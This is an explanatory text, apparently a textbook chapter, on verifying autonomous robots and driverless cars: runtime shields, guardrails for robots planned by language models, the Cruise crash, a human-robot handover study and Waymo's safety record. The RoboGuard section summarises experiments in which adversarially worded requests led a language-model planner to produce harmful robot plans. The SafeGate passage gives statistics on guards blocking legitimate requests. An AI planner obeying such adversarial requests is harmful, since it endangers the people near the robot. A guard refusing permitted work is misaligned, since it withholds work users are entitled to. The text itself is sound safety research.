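A Simplex monitor takes all control away from the planner, whereas a *shield* blocks only the actions that could lead to a violation and lets the planner choose among the rest. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields for learned policies in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). A *policy* is a program, often a neural network, that chooses an action in each state. Without a shield, a policy trained by trial and error would have to try dangerous actions to learn that they are dangerous.

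Suppose a robot moves along a corridor at a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step, its policy can raise the speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, and the robot then moves at the new speed. The robot is at speed 2, with five free cells before a wall.

| Action | New speed | Free cells after the move | Cells needed to stop after that | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 3 | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Blocks it |
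| Same speed | 2 | 3 | 1 | Allows it |
| Slower | 1 | 4 | 0 | Allows it |

The shield blocks acceleration because it would make hitting the wall unavoidable two steps later, even though it wouldn't cause a crash on this step or the next.

An algorithm computes such a table in advance by working backwards through a game, as in reactive synthesis, but starts from the set of crash states. It keeps adding states in which every available action could lead into the set. During operation, the shield blocks any action that could take the robot into the set. A robot outside the set always has at least one permitted action, because otherwise the algorithm would have added its state.

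The result depends on how accurately the model describes the corridor. If the model assumes that "slower" always works, but it sometimes has no effect on a wet floor, the shield will permit some dangerous actions. The designer can change the model so that slowing down may fail. But if the model allows it to fail every time, no moving robot is safe, so the shield will never let the robot start and the robot will be useless.

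Some language-model planners have similar protection. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes systems that remove unsafe actions from a plan and report the problem to the planner so that it can try again. Others reject any plan that would take the robot outside a precomputed set of safe states.

### RoboGuard: rules written by a language model

When used as a robot's planner, a large language model (a neural network trained on text) turns a request such as "go and check whether the door is closed" into a list of commands. The hazards often depend on what things mean, which a formula for stopping distance can't capture. For example, a robot should stay out of a room that is under construction or where someone wants privacy.

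*Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) had already enforced temporal-logic constraints on robots driven by language models. But Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, point out that such methods typically need people to list the constraints by hand, which is impractical if the robot doesn't know in advance what it will find. Their system, RoboGuard, has a second language model write the constraints:

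1. Before the robot starts work, its designer supplies general rules in English and a description of the robot's commands. In the main trials, the rules were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid hazardous areas.
2. As the robot moves, it builds a map that lists regions, objects and the connections between them.
3. The second language model receives the rules and the map, and writes constraints for this particular place. If region 7 is a construction area, it might write □ ¬*goto_7*. To stop the robot from blocking an exit, it can write □ (*goto_exit* → ◇ ¬*goto_exit*), which lets the robot go to the exit but requires it to leave again.
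4. RoboGuard turns the constraints into an automaton and runs the planner's list of commands through it. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard discards the plan and falls back on the safety constraints alone.

People can sometimes get around a language model's safety training with adversarial prompts, which are requests worded to mislead it. Such a prompt may mislead the planner, but it cannot directly reach the model that writes the constraints, because that model is not given the user's request.

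Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's output always satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposes. The theorem covers only step 4. If the second model leaves out a constraint in step 3, the automaton will approve a dangerous plan that satisfies the constraints it was given.

### Unsafe plans with and without the guard

The researchers tested a planner that used the language model GPT-4o. They wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests and tried all 70 in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials with each way of wording the requests.

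| How the request was worded | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially, to mislead the planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Adversarially, with access to the guard's constraints and map | Not reported | 5.2% |

The fall from 92.3% to 2.3% was measured with the planner under attack. The planner refused almost all the harmful requests that were worded plainly, so these figures don't measure how much RoboGuard would reduce ordinary mistakes.

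Ravichandran and colleagues also ran 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot. With adversarial wording, the unguarded planner complied with all of them and the guarded one with none. If the trials were independent, zero failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. The guarded planner did better on the real robot than in simulation, which the researchers attribute to being able to make the simulated scenes harder than the real ones.

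The guard did not appear to interfere with useful work, since the robot completed every safe task with and without it. But each setting had only ten such tasks, and most, such as counting chairs or inspecting a plant, seem unlikely to conflict with the rules. A harder test would use legitimate jobs that look dangerous, such as fetching a knife for a cook. Each check used one query to the language model and about 4,300 tokens, the fragments of text that such models process.

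Missing or unsuitable constraints caused RoboGuard's failures. In some trials, the second model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of environments, 4.3% of attacks succeeded when this model reasoned step by step before writing the constraints. Without that reasoning, 12.8% succeeded, and the figure rose to 25.7% when the model's answers were also more random. The theorem held in all three versions.

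RoboGuard also depends on the robot's map. In one demonstration, the robot was asked to hit a person when its map showed no people. RoboGuard let it explore and wrote a constraint once the robot had found someone. This worked because the robot detected the person. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly wrong map would cause safety failures.

### Two successors from 2026

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, tested RoboGuard on requests whose dangers were less obvious. Some hazards came from a combination of harmless things, some from the state of the room after the robot finished, and others from missing information. For example, "Bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" breaks no rule, but the robot doesn't know what is in the bottle.

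SafeGate uses a language model to list the possible hazards of a request and match them to human-written templates. It then follows fixed rules to authorise the request, reject it or ask the user a question.

| System | Unsafe requests authorised (of 100) | Safe requests authorised (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | 39 | 62 |
| GPT-4o with a custom prompt | 0 | 43 |
| SafeGate | 0 | 77 |

RoboGuard's 39% is far above the 2.3% in its own trials, where misleading wording disguised plainly harmful requests. This suggests that RoboGuard is much better at stopping known kinds of abuse than at detecting unexpected hazards. However, SafeGate's developers also built the benchmark, and a system tends to do well on the categories of danger its designers had in mind. In another 30 simulated scenarios, all hazardous, SafeGate blocked every request and RoboGuard blocked only two, but a system that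 refused everything would have matched SafeGate's score.

RoboGuard approves or discards a plan as a whole. RuleGraph, the system presented in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026), aims to keep the harmless part of a plan. In one example, a robot is asked to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven on with its door open. RoboGuard accepted the dangerous step, while RuleGraph dropped it and still moved the mitt.

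RuleGraph splits a request into parts, discards the unsafe ones and makes a separate plan for each relevant rule. It then merges these plans step by step and checks each merged plan against all the rules that apply to it. No harmful behaviour got through in its trials, and it completed the legitimate part of 81 of 97 long requests. But the rules are written in English, and a language model judges whether a plan obeys them, so its verdict isn't a proof. The model never sees the planner's justification, which therefore can't influence the verdict. Taheri and colleagues gave up temporal logic partly because the formulas that language models wrote for long tasks were sometimes incomplete or wrong. Proving that a plan satisfies a wrong formula may well be less useful than having a model judge it against the intended rule, even though the model can make mistakes.

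### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

All these designs rely on having a safe action available and a way to detect when to take it. SafeGate, for instance, halts the robot permanently if a task's safety conditions fail during operation. Halting is usually sensible for a household robot, but perhaps not if it would block a fire exit.

On 2 October 2023, a fallback made a crash in San Francisco worse. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles order suspending Cruise's permits that month, the car travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 mph (11 km/h) before it stopped again.

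The engineering firm Exponent investigated the collision for Cruise, which published the technical analysis in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car was meant to move out of the lane. One camera had the pedestrian's legs in view, but the software did not identify or track her as a person. In its recall report to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Cruise described the defect as a collision-detection system that could make the car pull over when it should stay where it was. Cruise recalled 950 cars and updated their software. It estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

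Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre had the same job as a Simplex backup, though it wasn't strictly one because the ordinary driving software carried it out. Both assumptions failed. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor collision but terrible when a person is under the car. To choose correctly, the software had to work out what the car had hit, a problem of perception and judgement much like those the planner has to solve. Better braking calculations wouldn't have helped, because the car had already stopped.

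The first impact shows a different gap. The 50-metre rule protects a car from obstacles that it detects at least 50 metres away. If someone lands in the road 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, a monitor can't switch to the backup controller in time to prevent the impact. The car would have to slow down whenever a person might end up in its path, and on city streets it would then hardly move.

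### How far the reply goes

Supporters of runtime assurance can reply that Cruise's crash is an argument for doing it properly. ASTM's standard covers only the conditions in which both the monitor and the backup are assured, and a collision detector that can't recognise a person on the ground would not meet it for city driving. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends using few hard-to-analyse components and an architecture that protects the system from them. Even an imperfect monitor is, on this view, better than trusting the planner alone, and Cruise could fix its fallback without verifying the rest of its software.

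This is a strong reply where the danger is a quantity a simple sensor can measure, such as height above the ground. Farrell and colleagues describe another example, a monitor that checks the distance between a gantry robot and a worker in a simulated warehouse. They also report that monitors on a debris-grasping robot detected faults that researchers had deliberately introduced. The reply is weaker for a car among pedestrians, because engineers can exclude a condition from the coverage only if they have thought of it and the car can detect it. Cruise's repair also came after the crash, and a rule to stay put will be wrong in other situations, such as on a railway crossing.

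The benefit of an imperfect monitor depends on how often it fails at the same time as the planner. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to deal with one mistake in 100. If the failures are independent, the car has an accident about once in 100,000 hours. But if half of the planner's mistakes come from a perception error that also makes the monitor miss the danger, the car has an accident about once in 2,000 hours. Researchers have a formula for the more favourable case of a monitor that may be perfect. This formula comes up again in the discussion of the reliability of driverless cars.

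Giving the monitor its own sensors would make it less likely to fail for the same reason as the system it checks. A simple sensor under Cruise's car might have detected the pedestrian when the main perception software did not, but its designers would have had to anticipate that someone could be there.

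## Combining proofs, simulation and physical trials

Different verification methods can miss the same fault if they rest on the same assumption. If the people who build a model and a simulator both assume that a robot's gripper never slips, neither tool will show what happens when it does. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human--Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues addressed this problem by checking one task with a probabilistic model, a simulator and physical trials. They treated every disagreement between the results as a sign that a model or a requirement might be wrong.

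### Handing over a table leg

BERT 2 is the upper half of a humanoid robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. In the study, it helps a person assemble a table. When the person signals, BERT 2 picks up a table leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person replies, looks at the leg, takes hold of it and pulls gently. BERT 2 should let go only if its sensors confirm, within a time limit, that the person is looking at the leg (gaze), has a hand on it (location) and is taking its weight (pressure).

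The main requirement was a success rate of at least 95% for use in a factory, or 60% for a research prototype. Webster and colleagues started with a rate because two yes-or-no results can agree even when the models behind them differ considerably.

| | What it represented | Main simplifications | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic model | The person, the robot, its three sensors and a clock, in about 300 lines | No physical motion; the person always does the right thing; each sensor is right 95% of the time, which was a guess | The probability of success over every possible run |
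| Simulator | The robot's real control code, with simulated physics and sensors | The person is a simplified head and hand | The share of simulated runs that succeed |
| Physical trials | The real robot and ten volunteers, with ten trials each | The volunteers had practised and were trying to succeed; eight had experience of robotics | The share of trials that succeed |

The researchers analysed the first of these with PRISM, a model checker that calculates the probability that a property holds.

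### From 100%, 80% and 88% to agreement

The model gave a success rate of 99.9995%, but only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded in the simulator because the robot sometimes dropped the leg before the person took it. Nobody had considered this possibility, so the model had no state for it. The simulator's check started only after the sensors confirmed that the person was ready, so it would also have missed a leg dropped before then. The researchers changed it to start when the robot grasped the leg.

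They then had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times, and it dropped the leg three times. The simulator had exaggerated the problem, partly because it used placeholder values for properties such as the leg's material and inertia. In the trials with volunteers, 88 of 100 handovers succeeded. The robot dropped the leg in two of the failures. In seven, the pressure sensor missed the person's pull, and in three, the motion-tracking system lost track of the leg and reported the wrong position for it.

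The researchers used these results to correct the simulator. They entered better physical values, made the simulated tracking fail at the observed rate, and lowered the minimum pull of the simulated person from 5 newtons to 1. After these changes, 439 of 500 runs (87.8%) succeeded.

The model was harder to correct, because its result stayed at almost 100% even after the researchers replaced the guessed sensor error rates with measured ones. The model let the robot keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds, until all three were right. If each sensor is right 95% of the time, all three are right in about 86% of readings (0.95³). Six bad readings in a row would happen about eight times in a million, provided that each reading is independent of the last. But the recordings showed that the missed pulls came from people who pulled more gently than usual, and someone who pulls gently will probably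 do so at the next reading too.

The researchers therefore changed the model so that it read each sensor once per handover. Of the 98 trials in which the robot kept its grip, the pressure sensor worked in 91 and the location sensor in 95, so the model's success rate became

(91/98) × (95/98) = 90.0%.

Including the 2% chance of dropping the leg brought it down to 88.2%. The last correction came from the simulator, where the control code crashed in one of the 500 runs because it failed to connect to the motion planner and didn't handle the error. Including this 0.2% chance brought the model's result to 88.0%.

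If the real robot crashes at the same rate as the simulated one, there is an 82% chance that the crash would not occur in 100 trials. A simulated handover took 69 seconds on average and needed no volunteers, so the researchers could do enough runs to find the crash. The crash may have been a side effect of running the simulation on a busy computer, but they couldn't rule out that it would also happen on the real robot.

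### How much the agreement is worth

The final figures were 88.0%, 87.8% and 88.0%. The model's figure is essentially the product of failure rates from the trials, so it had to come out near 88%. The researchers had also adjusted the simulated pull by trial and error until the simulator roughly reproduced the trials. The three figures are therefore not independent confirmations of one result, but their agreement does show that the known kinds of failure are enough to account for the results. A stronger test would be to use the corrected models to predict the success rate under new conditions, such as untrained people or a heavier object, and then run those trials.

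The agreement doesn't reduce the statistical uncertainty either. If the trials were independent, 88 successes in 100 would be compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 94%. One volunteer accounted for four of the twelve failures, so the real uncertainty may be larger. The conclusion that BERT 2 misses the 95% target is still well supported, because a robot that met it would have less than a 1% chance of failing at least 12 times in 100. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the trials alone would have given a similar success rate, but argue that the agreement increases confidence in it. The agreement seems less valuable than the errors they found on the way: the dropped leg, the check that started too late, the sensor readings that were not independent, and the crash.

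### One requirement with several meanings

The researchers also checked other requirements, but did not try to reconcile the results.

| Requirement | Model | Simulation | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person is ready, the robot hands over the leg | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| If the person is not ready, the robot keeps hold of it | 100% | 53 of 53 | Never arose |
| The robot always makes a decision or times out | 99.8% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
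| The robot starts at restricted speed | Not represented | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Within 10 cm of the person, the robot's hand moves at less than 250 mm/s | Not represented | Never arose | 90 of 90 |

(A sentence in the paper gives 78 as the number of trials that broke the starting-speed requirement, but its results table lists 78 passes and 20 failures.)

The program scored perfectly on the first requirement in simulation because the check counted a person as ready when the sensors reported it. The check could therefore establish only that the program responds correctly to its sensor readings. In the physical trials, observers judged readiness from what the person did, and ten times the person was ready but the sensors failed to detect it.

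The second requirement has the best results in the table but probably the weakest evidence. Letting go too early could drop a table leg on someone's foot. Every volunteer was ready in every trial, so the trials could not measure how often the sensors wrongly report that an unready person is ready. Because no such error had occurred, the researchers set its rate in the model to zero, and the model's 100% depends on that assumption. The simulated person was always ready too, and the 53 passes were runs in which the sensors had wrongly reported that the person was not ready. Webster and colleagues point out both the missing case in the trials and the simulator's definition of "ready", neither of which is apparent from the figures "100%" and "53 of 53" alone.

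### Three formal methods on a lane change

*Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2019) also applied three methods to one component, but all three were formal. The component, part of the driving software that the company Zenuity was developing, manages the stages of a lane change. It sits between a planner that requests "left" or "right" and another that works out the path. The requirement was that the car always moves to the side it has indicated. An earlier study had already found that the car could indicate right, check the traffic on the right and then move left, so this was a test of how well each method could expose a known fault.

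| Method | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory control theory, a framework for generating and checking controllers | Modelled the code as a state machine in which a lane change to the wrong side leads to a dead end | Found that the dead end was reachable, in under a second, and gave a counterexample 43 events long |
| Model checking | Translated the code into a 250-line description in the language TLA+ | Found a counterexample 5 steps long |
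| Deductive verification, which proves that each procedure meets stated conditions | Rewrote the code in SPARK, a language for safety-critical programs, and added conditions to its procedures | Proved most of the conditions, but not the lane-change requirement |

The two counterexamples probably differ in length because one step in TLA+ can cover a whole procedure, while the state machine splits the same procedure into several events. Like many failed proofs, the failed SPARK proof did not show whether the code was wrong or the conditions were too weak, but the two counterexamples suggest that the code was wrong.

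SPARK is better at finding errors such as division by zero, and checking for these would have greatly complicated the other two models. Selvaraj and colleagues conclude that no single method was sufficient. But the three methods were not fully independent, because the researchers translated the original MATLAB code by hand each time. If they had misunderstood a line, the mistake could have appeared in all three versions. Even the SPARK proofs apply to the rewritten program and not to the code in the car.

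### Simulation against hardware

Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, worked on a robot arm meant to catch spent rocket stages in orbit. They wrote 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions, touching the target in the right place and applying the right force. They used these requirements both for proofs in Dafny, a program verifier, and for generating runtime monitors. This reduces the risk that two methods will check different versions of a requirement, as happened with BERT 2.

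The researchers ran the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. According to the 2026 workshop report by Farrell and colleagues, some requirements that appeared to be satisfied in simulation ran into hardware limitations on the testbed. Such a gap could arise, for example, because a simulator provides the exact point where the gripper touches the target, while a real robot has to estimate it from imperfect sensors. A proof about the grasping algorithm wouldn't reveal this gap unless its model included the sensor errors.

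### A different method for each component

Engineers can also use a different method for each component, as researchers did for the search-and-rescue rover described earlier. *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (2019) does this for a planetary rover. It describes each component's assumptions and guarantees in first-order logic, a standard language for precise statements about objects and their properties. These contracts guide the more detailed verification of each component. *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (2020) allows ordinary software testing for a component whose code nobody can inspect. If one component's guarantee implies the next one's assumption, engineers can combine the two results, whatever methods produced them.

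*Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) applies several verification methods to a simulation of NASA's Mars rover. The researchers added an agent that visits three sites in whichever order is safe, given the wind and radiation. They used Dafny to verify the interface between the agent and its environment, and runtime monitors to check the assumptions behind that proof. Such monitors can warn when a proof no longer applies, as happened with the careless driver in the cruise-control experiment.

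The combined results may still not prove the property people wanted to verify. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) derives from a rover's contracts that it recharges fully when required. An earlier method had shown that the rover never runs out of battery. The paper describes these properties as fairly closely related, but neither implies the other. A rover that checked its battery only at each destination could run flat on a long drive before a recharge was "required". A rover that parked forever with half its charge left would never run out, but it would never recharge either.

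With the earlier method, engineers had to state the property they wanted and then show that the contracts implied it. The newer method starts from the contracts and derives properties of the system, which may include some that nobody expected. Someone still has to compare these properties with what the mission requires.

### What "near" means

Contracts can also appear to fit together when they don't. Suppose a handover robot has a supervisor, which decides how fast the arm may move, and an arm controller. Both contracts contain the formula

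□ (near → slow),

which means that whenever a person is near, the supervisor orders slow motion. The supervisor guarantees this. The arm controller assumes it, and guarantees in return that the arm never hits anyone at more than a gentle speed.

The supervisor's developers define "near" as within 10 cm. The controller's developers know that the arm needs 12 cm to slow down, so they define "near" as within 20 cm. Each team verifies its own component, and both pass. When the teams connect the two, the order to slow down arrives at 10 cm, and the arm is still moving too fast when it reaches the person. A tool that compares the formulas symbol by symbol would report no problem, because they match.

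Replacing "near" with a distance would expose this mismatch, but even a distance can be interpreted in more than one way. BERT 2's speed requirement applies within 10 cm of a person. The robot and the person came that close in the physical trials but never in the simulations. Webster and colleagues say the simulation result is possible given the length of the table leg between them. Applying the requirement therefore depends on whether a table leg in the robot's hand counts as part of the robot.

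### From separate results to one argument

In their 2026 workshop report, Farrell and colleagues ask how anyone can be sure that different methods are verifying the same property. A shared name or formula is not enough to establish this, as BERT 2's "ready" and the example of "near" show.

Combining methods also raises the questions of whether they give different levels of confidence and whether the total can be quantified. *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* proposes broad categories of confidence for verification techniques, but their suitability still needed further investigation. Confidence seems to depend at least as much on the assumptions as on the technique. A model checker searched every state of BERT 2's model and found that the robot never lets go too early, but that result relies on an error rate that nobody measured. The 90 trials of hand speed were run on the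 real robot, but they were only a sample and relied on the robot's own sensors. The next section discusses one way to combine proof and test evidence numerically.

Another open question is how to combine formal and informal results in a single defensible argument. Engineers usually present that argument as an *assurance case*. They start from a claim such as "the control system is acceptably safe", divide it into smaller claims (often one per hazard), and keep dividing until evidence can support each claim directly. They also record assumptions, such as "all hazards have been identified".

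Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automate part of this work for software modelled in RoboChart, a graphical language for robots:

1. An engineer rewrites a requirement using a template in restricted English.
2. A program turns it into a formal property of the RoboChart model.
3. A suitable tool checks the property. PRISM handles probabilities, another model checker handles the order and timing of events, and a proof assistant can show that the software never deadlocks.
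4. Another program adds the result to the assurance case, under the claim it supports.

If the software model changes but the requirements stay the same, the programs can repeat the checks and update the evidence without manual work. Assurance cases can otherwise go on citing results for an old version of the system. Yan and colleagues tried the method on four systems, including a mail-delivery robot and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. Where earlier researchers had written the formal properties by hand, the generated properties gave the same verdicts.

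The method may save little time on a first check. Rewriting a requirement takes the engineer 5 to 10 minutes, and this avoids 3 to 10 minutes of writing a formal property and 1 or 2 minutes of updating the assurance case. An expert who could write the property directly might save no time until the model changes. The four models were also small, and the researchers have yet to show that the method works on industrial systems.

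The method keeps the link between a claim and its evidence up to date, but it assumes that the requirements and the RoboChart model are valid. With a model like BERT 2's, it could automatically file a result of "100%" as evidence that the robot never lets go too early. A reviewer could see the weakness in that evidence only if someone had also recorded the assumption that the sensors never mistake an unready person for a ready one.

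### How large a part proof can play

The computer scientists Joseph Sifakis and David Harel (2023) argue in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate an autonomous system as a whole. Sifakis knows formal methods well, having shared a Turing Award for his part in developing model checking. The handover study partly supports their view. The formal model could not represent the speed of the robot's hand, and the success rate it gave was badly wrong until the trials supplied realistic numbers.

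Luckcuck gives proof a larger part, alongside other techniques. He wants engineers to use the most robust methods available, and considers checking the system's executive decisions arguably the most important of the challenges that come from the system's own design. He doesn't dismiss simulation, and cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a simple simulator could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test. This is encouraging, but reproducing a known bug is much easier than finding an unknown one, such as the Remote Agent's deadlock, which never appeared in testing.

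These positions are compatible as long as one is about the whole system and the other about its parts. They conflict over whether proofs about the parts can support a conclusion about the whole. The modular rover work suggests that they can, if every component has a contract and the contracts fit together. But people and weather have no contracts. BERT 2's volunteers came about as close to having one as people can, since they had clear instructions and had practised until they succeeded three times in a row, but some still pulled too gently for the sensor. For a robot that works with people, Sifakis and Harel therefore seem to be right about the whole system, at least for now.

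Even so, the decision software should not be left to testing alone. In the lane-change study, a tool took less than a second to find a sequence of 43 events that ends with the car on the wrong side, and a tester could easily miss such a sequence. Selvaraj and colleagues also suggest turning the model checker's counterexamples into test scenarios, so that engineers can see whether a fault in the model also occurs when they run the software.

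## Driverless cars: what road miles and proofs say about reliability

Sifakis and Harel would judge an autonomous system as a whole by simulation and testing. The obvious way to test a driverless car is to drive it, and a regulator would like the result as a number, such as the chance of a fatal crash per mile. Fatal crashes are so rare that estimating this chance takes an enormous number of miles. A proof may be much quicker, but it gives a yes-or-no answer about a model instead of a rate. Statisticians have found ways to combine both kinds of evidence in one estimate. The record of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, shows why both matter. Its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, yet they repeatedly drove past stopped school buses.

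### Three divided by the miles

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of failing on every mile, and what happens on one mile has no influence on the next. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 miles without a failure, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the car's failure rate is at most about three per 1,000 miles. The 95% means that a car with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of driving those miles without a failure. It is not the probability that the claim is true.

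In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this calculation to driverless cars for the research organisation RAND. Crashes on US roads had killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that a driverless car is at least that safe, its makers would need

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. A single death during the test would raise the constant from 3 to about 4.7 and the distance to 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just putting a limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as safe as human drivers. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million clean miles would be enough for them.

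The bound holds only if the miles are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider tests in which one failure can make the next more likely. Suppose each failure is followed by another 90% of the time, so failures come in runs of ten on average. For the same overall failure rate, there are a tenth as many runs as there would be independent failures. A clean record is then much easier to get by luck, and the bound rises from 3/n to about 30/n.

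The test miles also have to resemble the miles that the claim is about, and the car has to stay the same. In a mailing-list discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini defends RAND's conclusion but points out that it assumes the system and the way it is used don't change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies this strictly, accepting only tests of the same software version as support for a reliability claim.

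### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
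| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The total is almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but it is not the test RAND described. The table combines deaths with serious injuries, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone died. More importantly, the miles come from many versions of the software. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles by March, so it added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, one version would have to run for more than 16 months without an update to cover 275 million miles.

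The comparison with human drivers is stronger. The figures imply that Waymo had three crashes with serious injuries or deaths over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. Even if Waymo was lucky and its long-run average for that distance is nearly nine, its rate would still be about 85% below that of human drivers.

It is harder to be sure that the comparison is fair. Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive but not for the time of day. Its human benchmark includes drunk drivers and leaves out freeways. None of the five areas gets much snow, and Quartz reports that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has already mapped. Some likely errors make human drivers look safer than they are, because many of their crashes are never reported to the police and Waymo corrects for this only in the injury figures. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the crash data are public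 and its methods have been peer reviewed.

These figures are good evidence that the fleet has had far fewer injury crashes than average drivers in those places, but weaker evidence about deaths, driving in snow, or future software versions. Waymo treats them as a check after the fact and uses a separate safety case to decide whether to release each new version.

### Cars that would not wait for a school bus

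Texas drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta slowed or stopped for such buses, then drove past them while the signals were still active.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its software is designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature was already in place when a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, cars waiting for school buses sometimes misidentified themselves as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and could drive on to clear the road.

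Two rules conflicted, and the wrong one had priority. Dennis's small decision program, which followed a path despite believing there was an obstacle, had the same kind of fault. Waymo reversed the priority, so a car no longer moves out of the way when it should be waiting for a school bus. Waymo installed the fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

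The violations continued after Waymo sent the Austin school district a letter on 5 November reassuring it about software updates. The district reported 19 violations to NHTSA, five of them from after the letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Delays in installing the fix might explain some of those five, but they can't explain a violation on 1 December, which the district cited in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* as evidence that the changes had not solved the problem.

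The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes a later case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus.

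The change of priority could not have prevented this, because it applied only when a car had identified a bus as signalling, and a person had wrongly indicated to this car that the bus was not. Waymo's cars may have had wider trouble recognising bus signals. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the company had spent part of December collecting data on the district's buses, apparently so that its cars would read their signals better.

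On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix. The monthly rate could still have fallen, since the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period after the fix was nearly a year long. Waymo said it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can break the rule without being cited.

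### A good average and a broken rule

When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The safety researcher Philip Koopman objected to a similar statement in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He took it to mean that people should overlook an avoidable danger to children because the cars are safe overall.

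The crash figures, even if accurate, don't measure how safely the cars behave around school buses. The violations in the recall caused no collisions, so they added nothing to the crash count. Even if one violation in 100 injured a child, 50 violations would add, on average, half a crash to the fleet's total of roughly 180 injury crashes, which is too small a change to detect in its injury rate.

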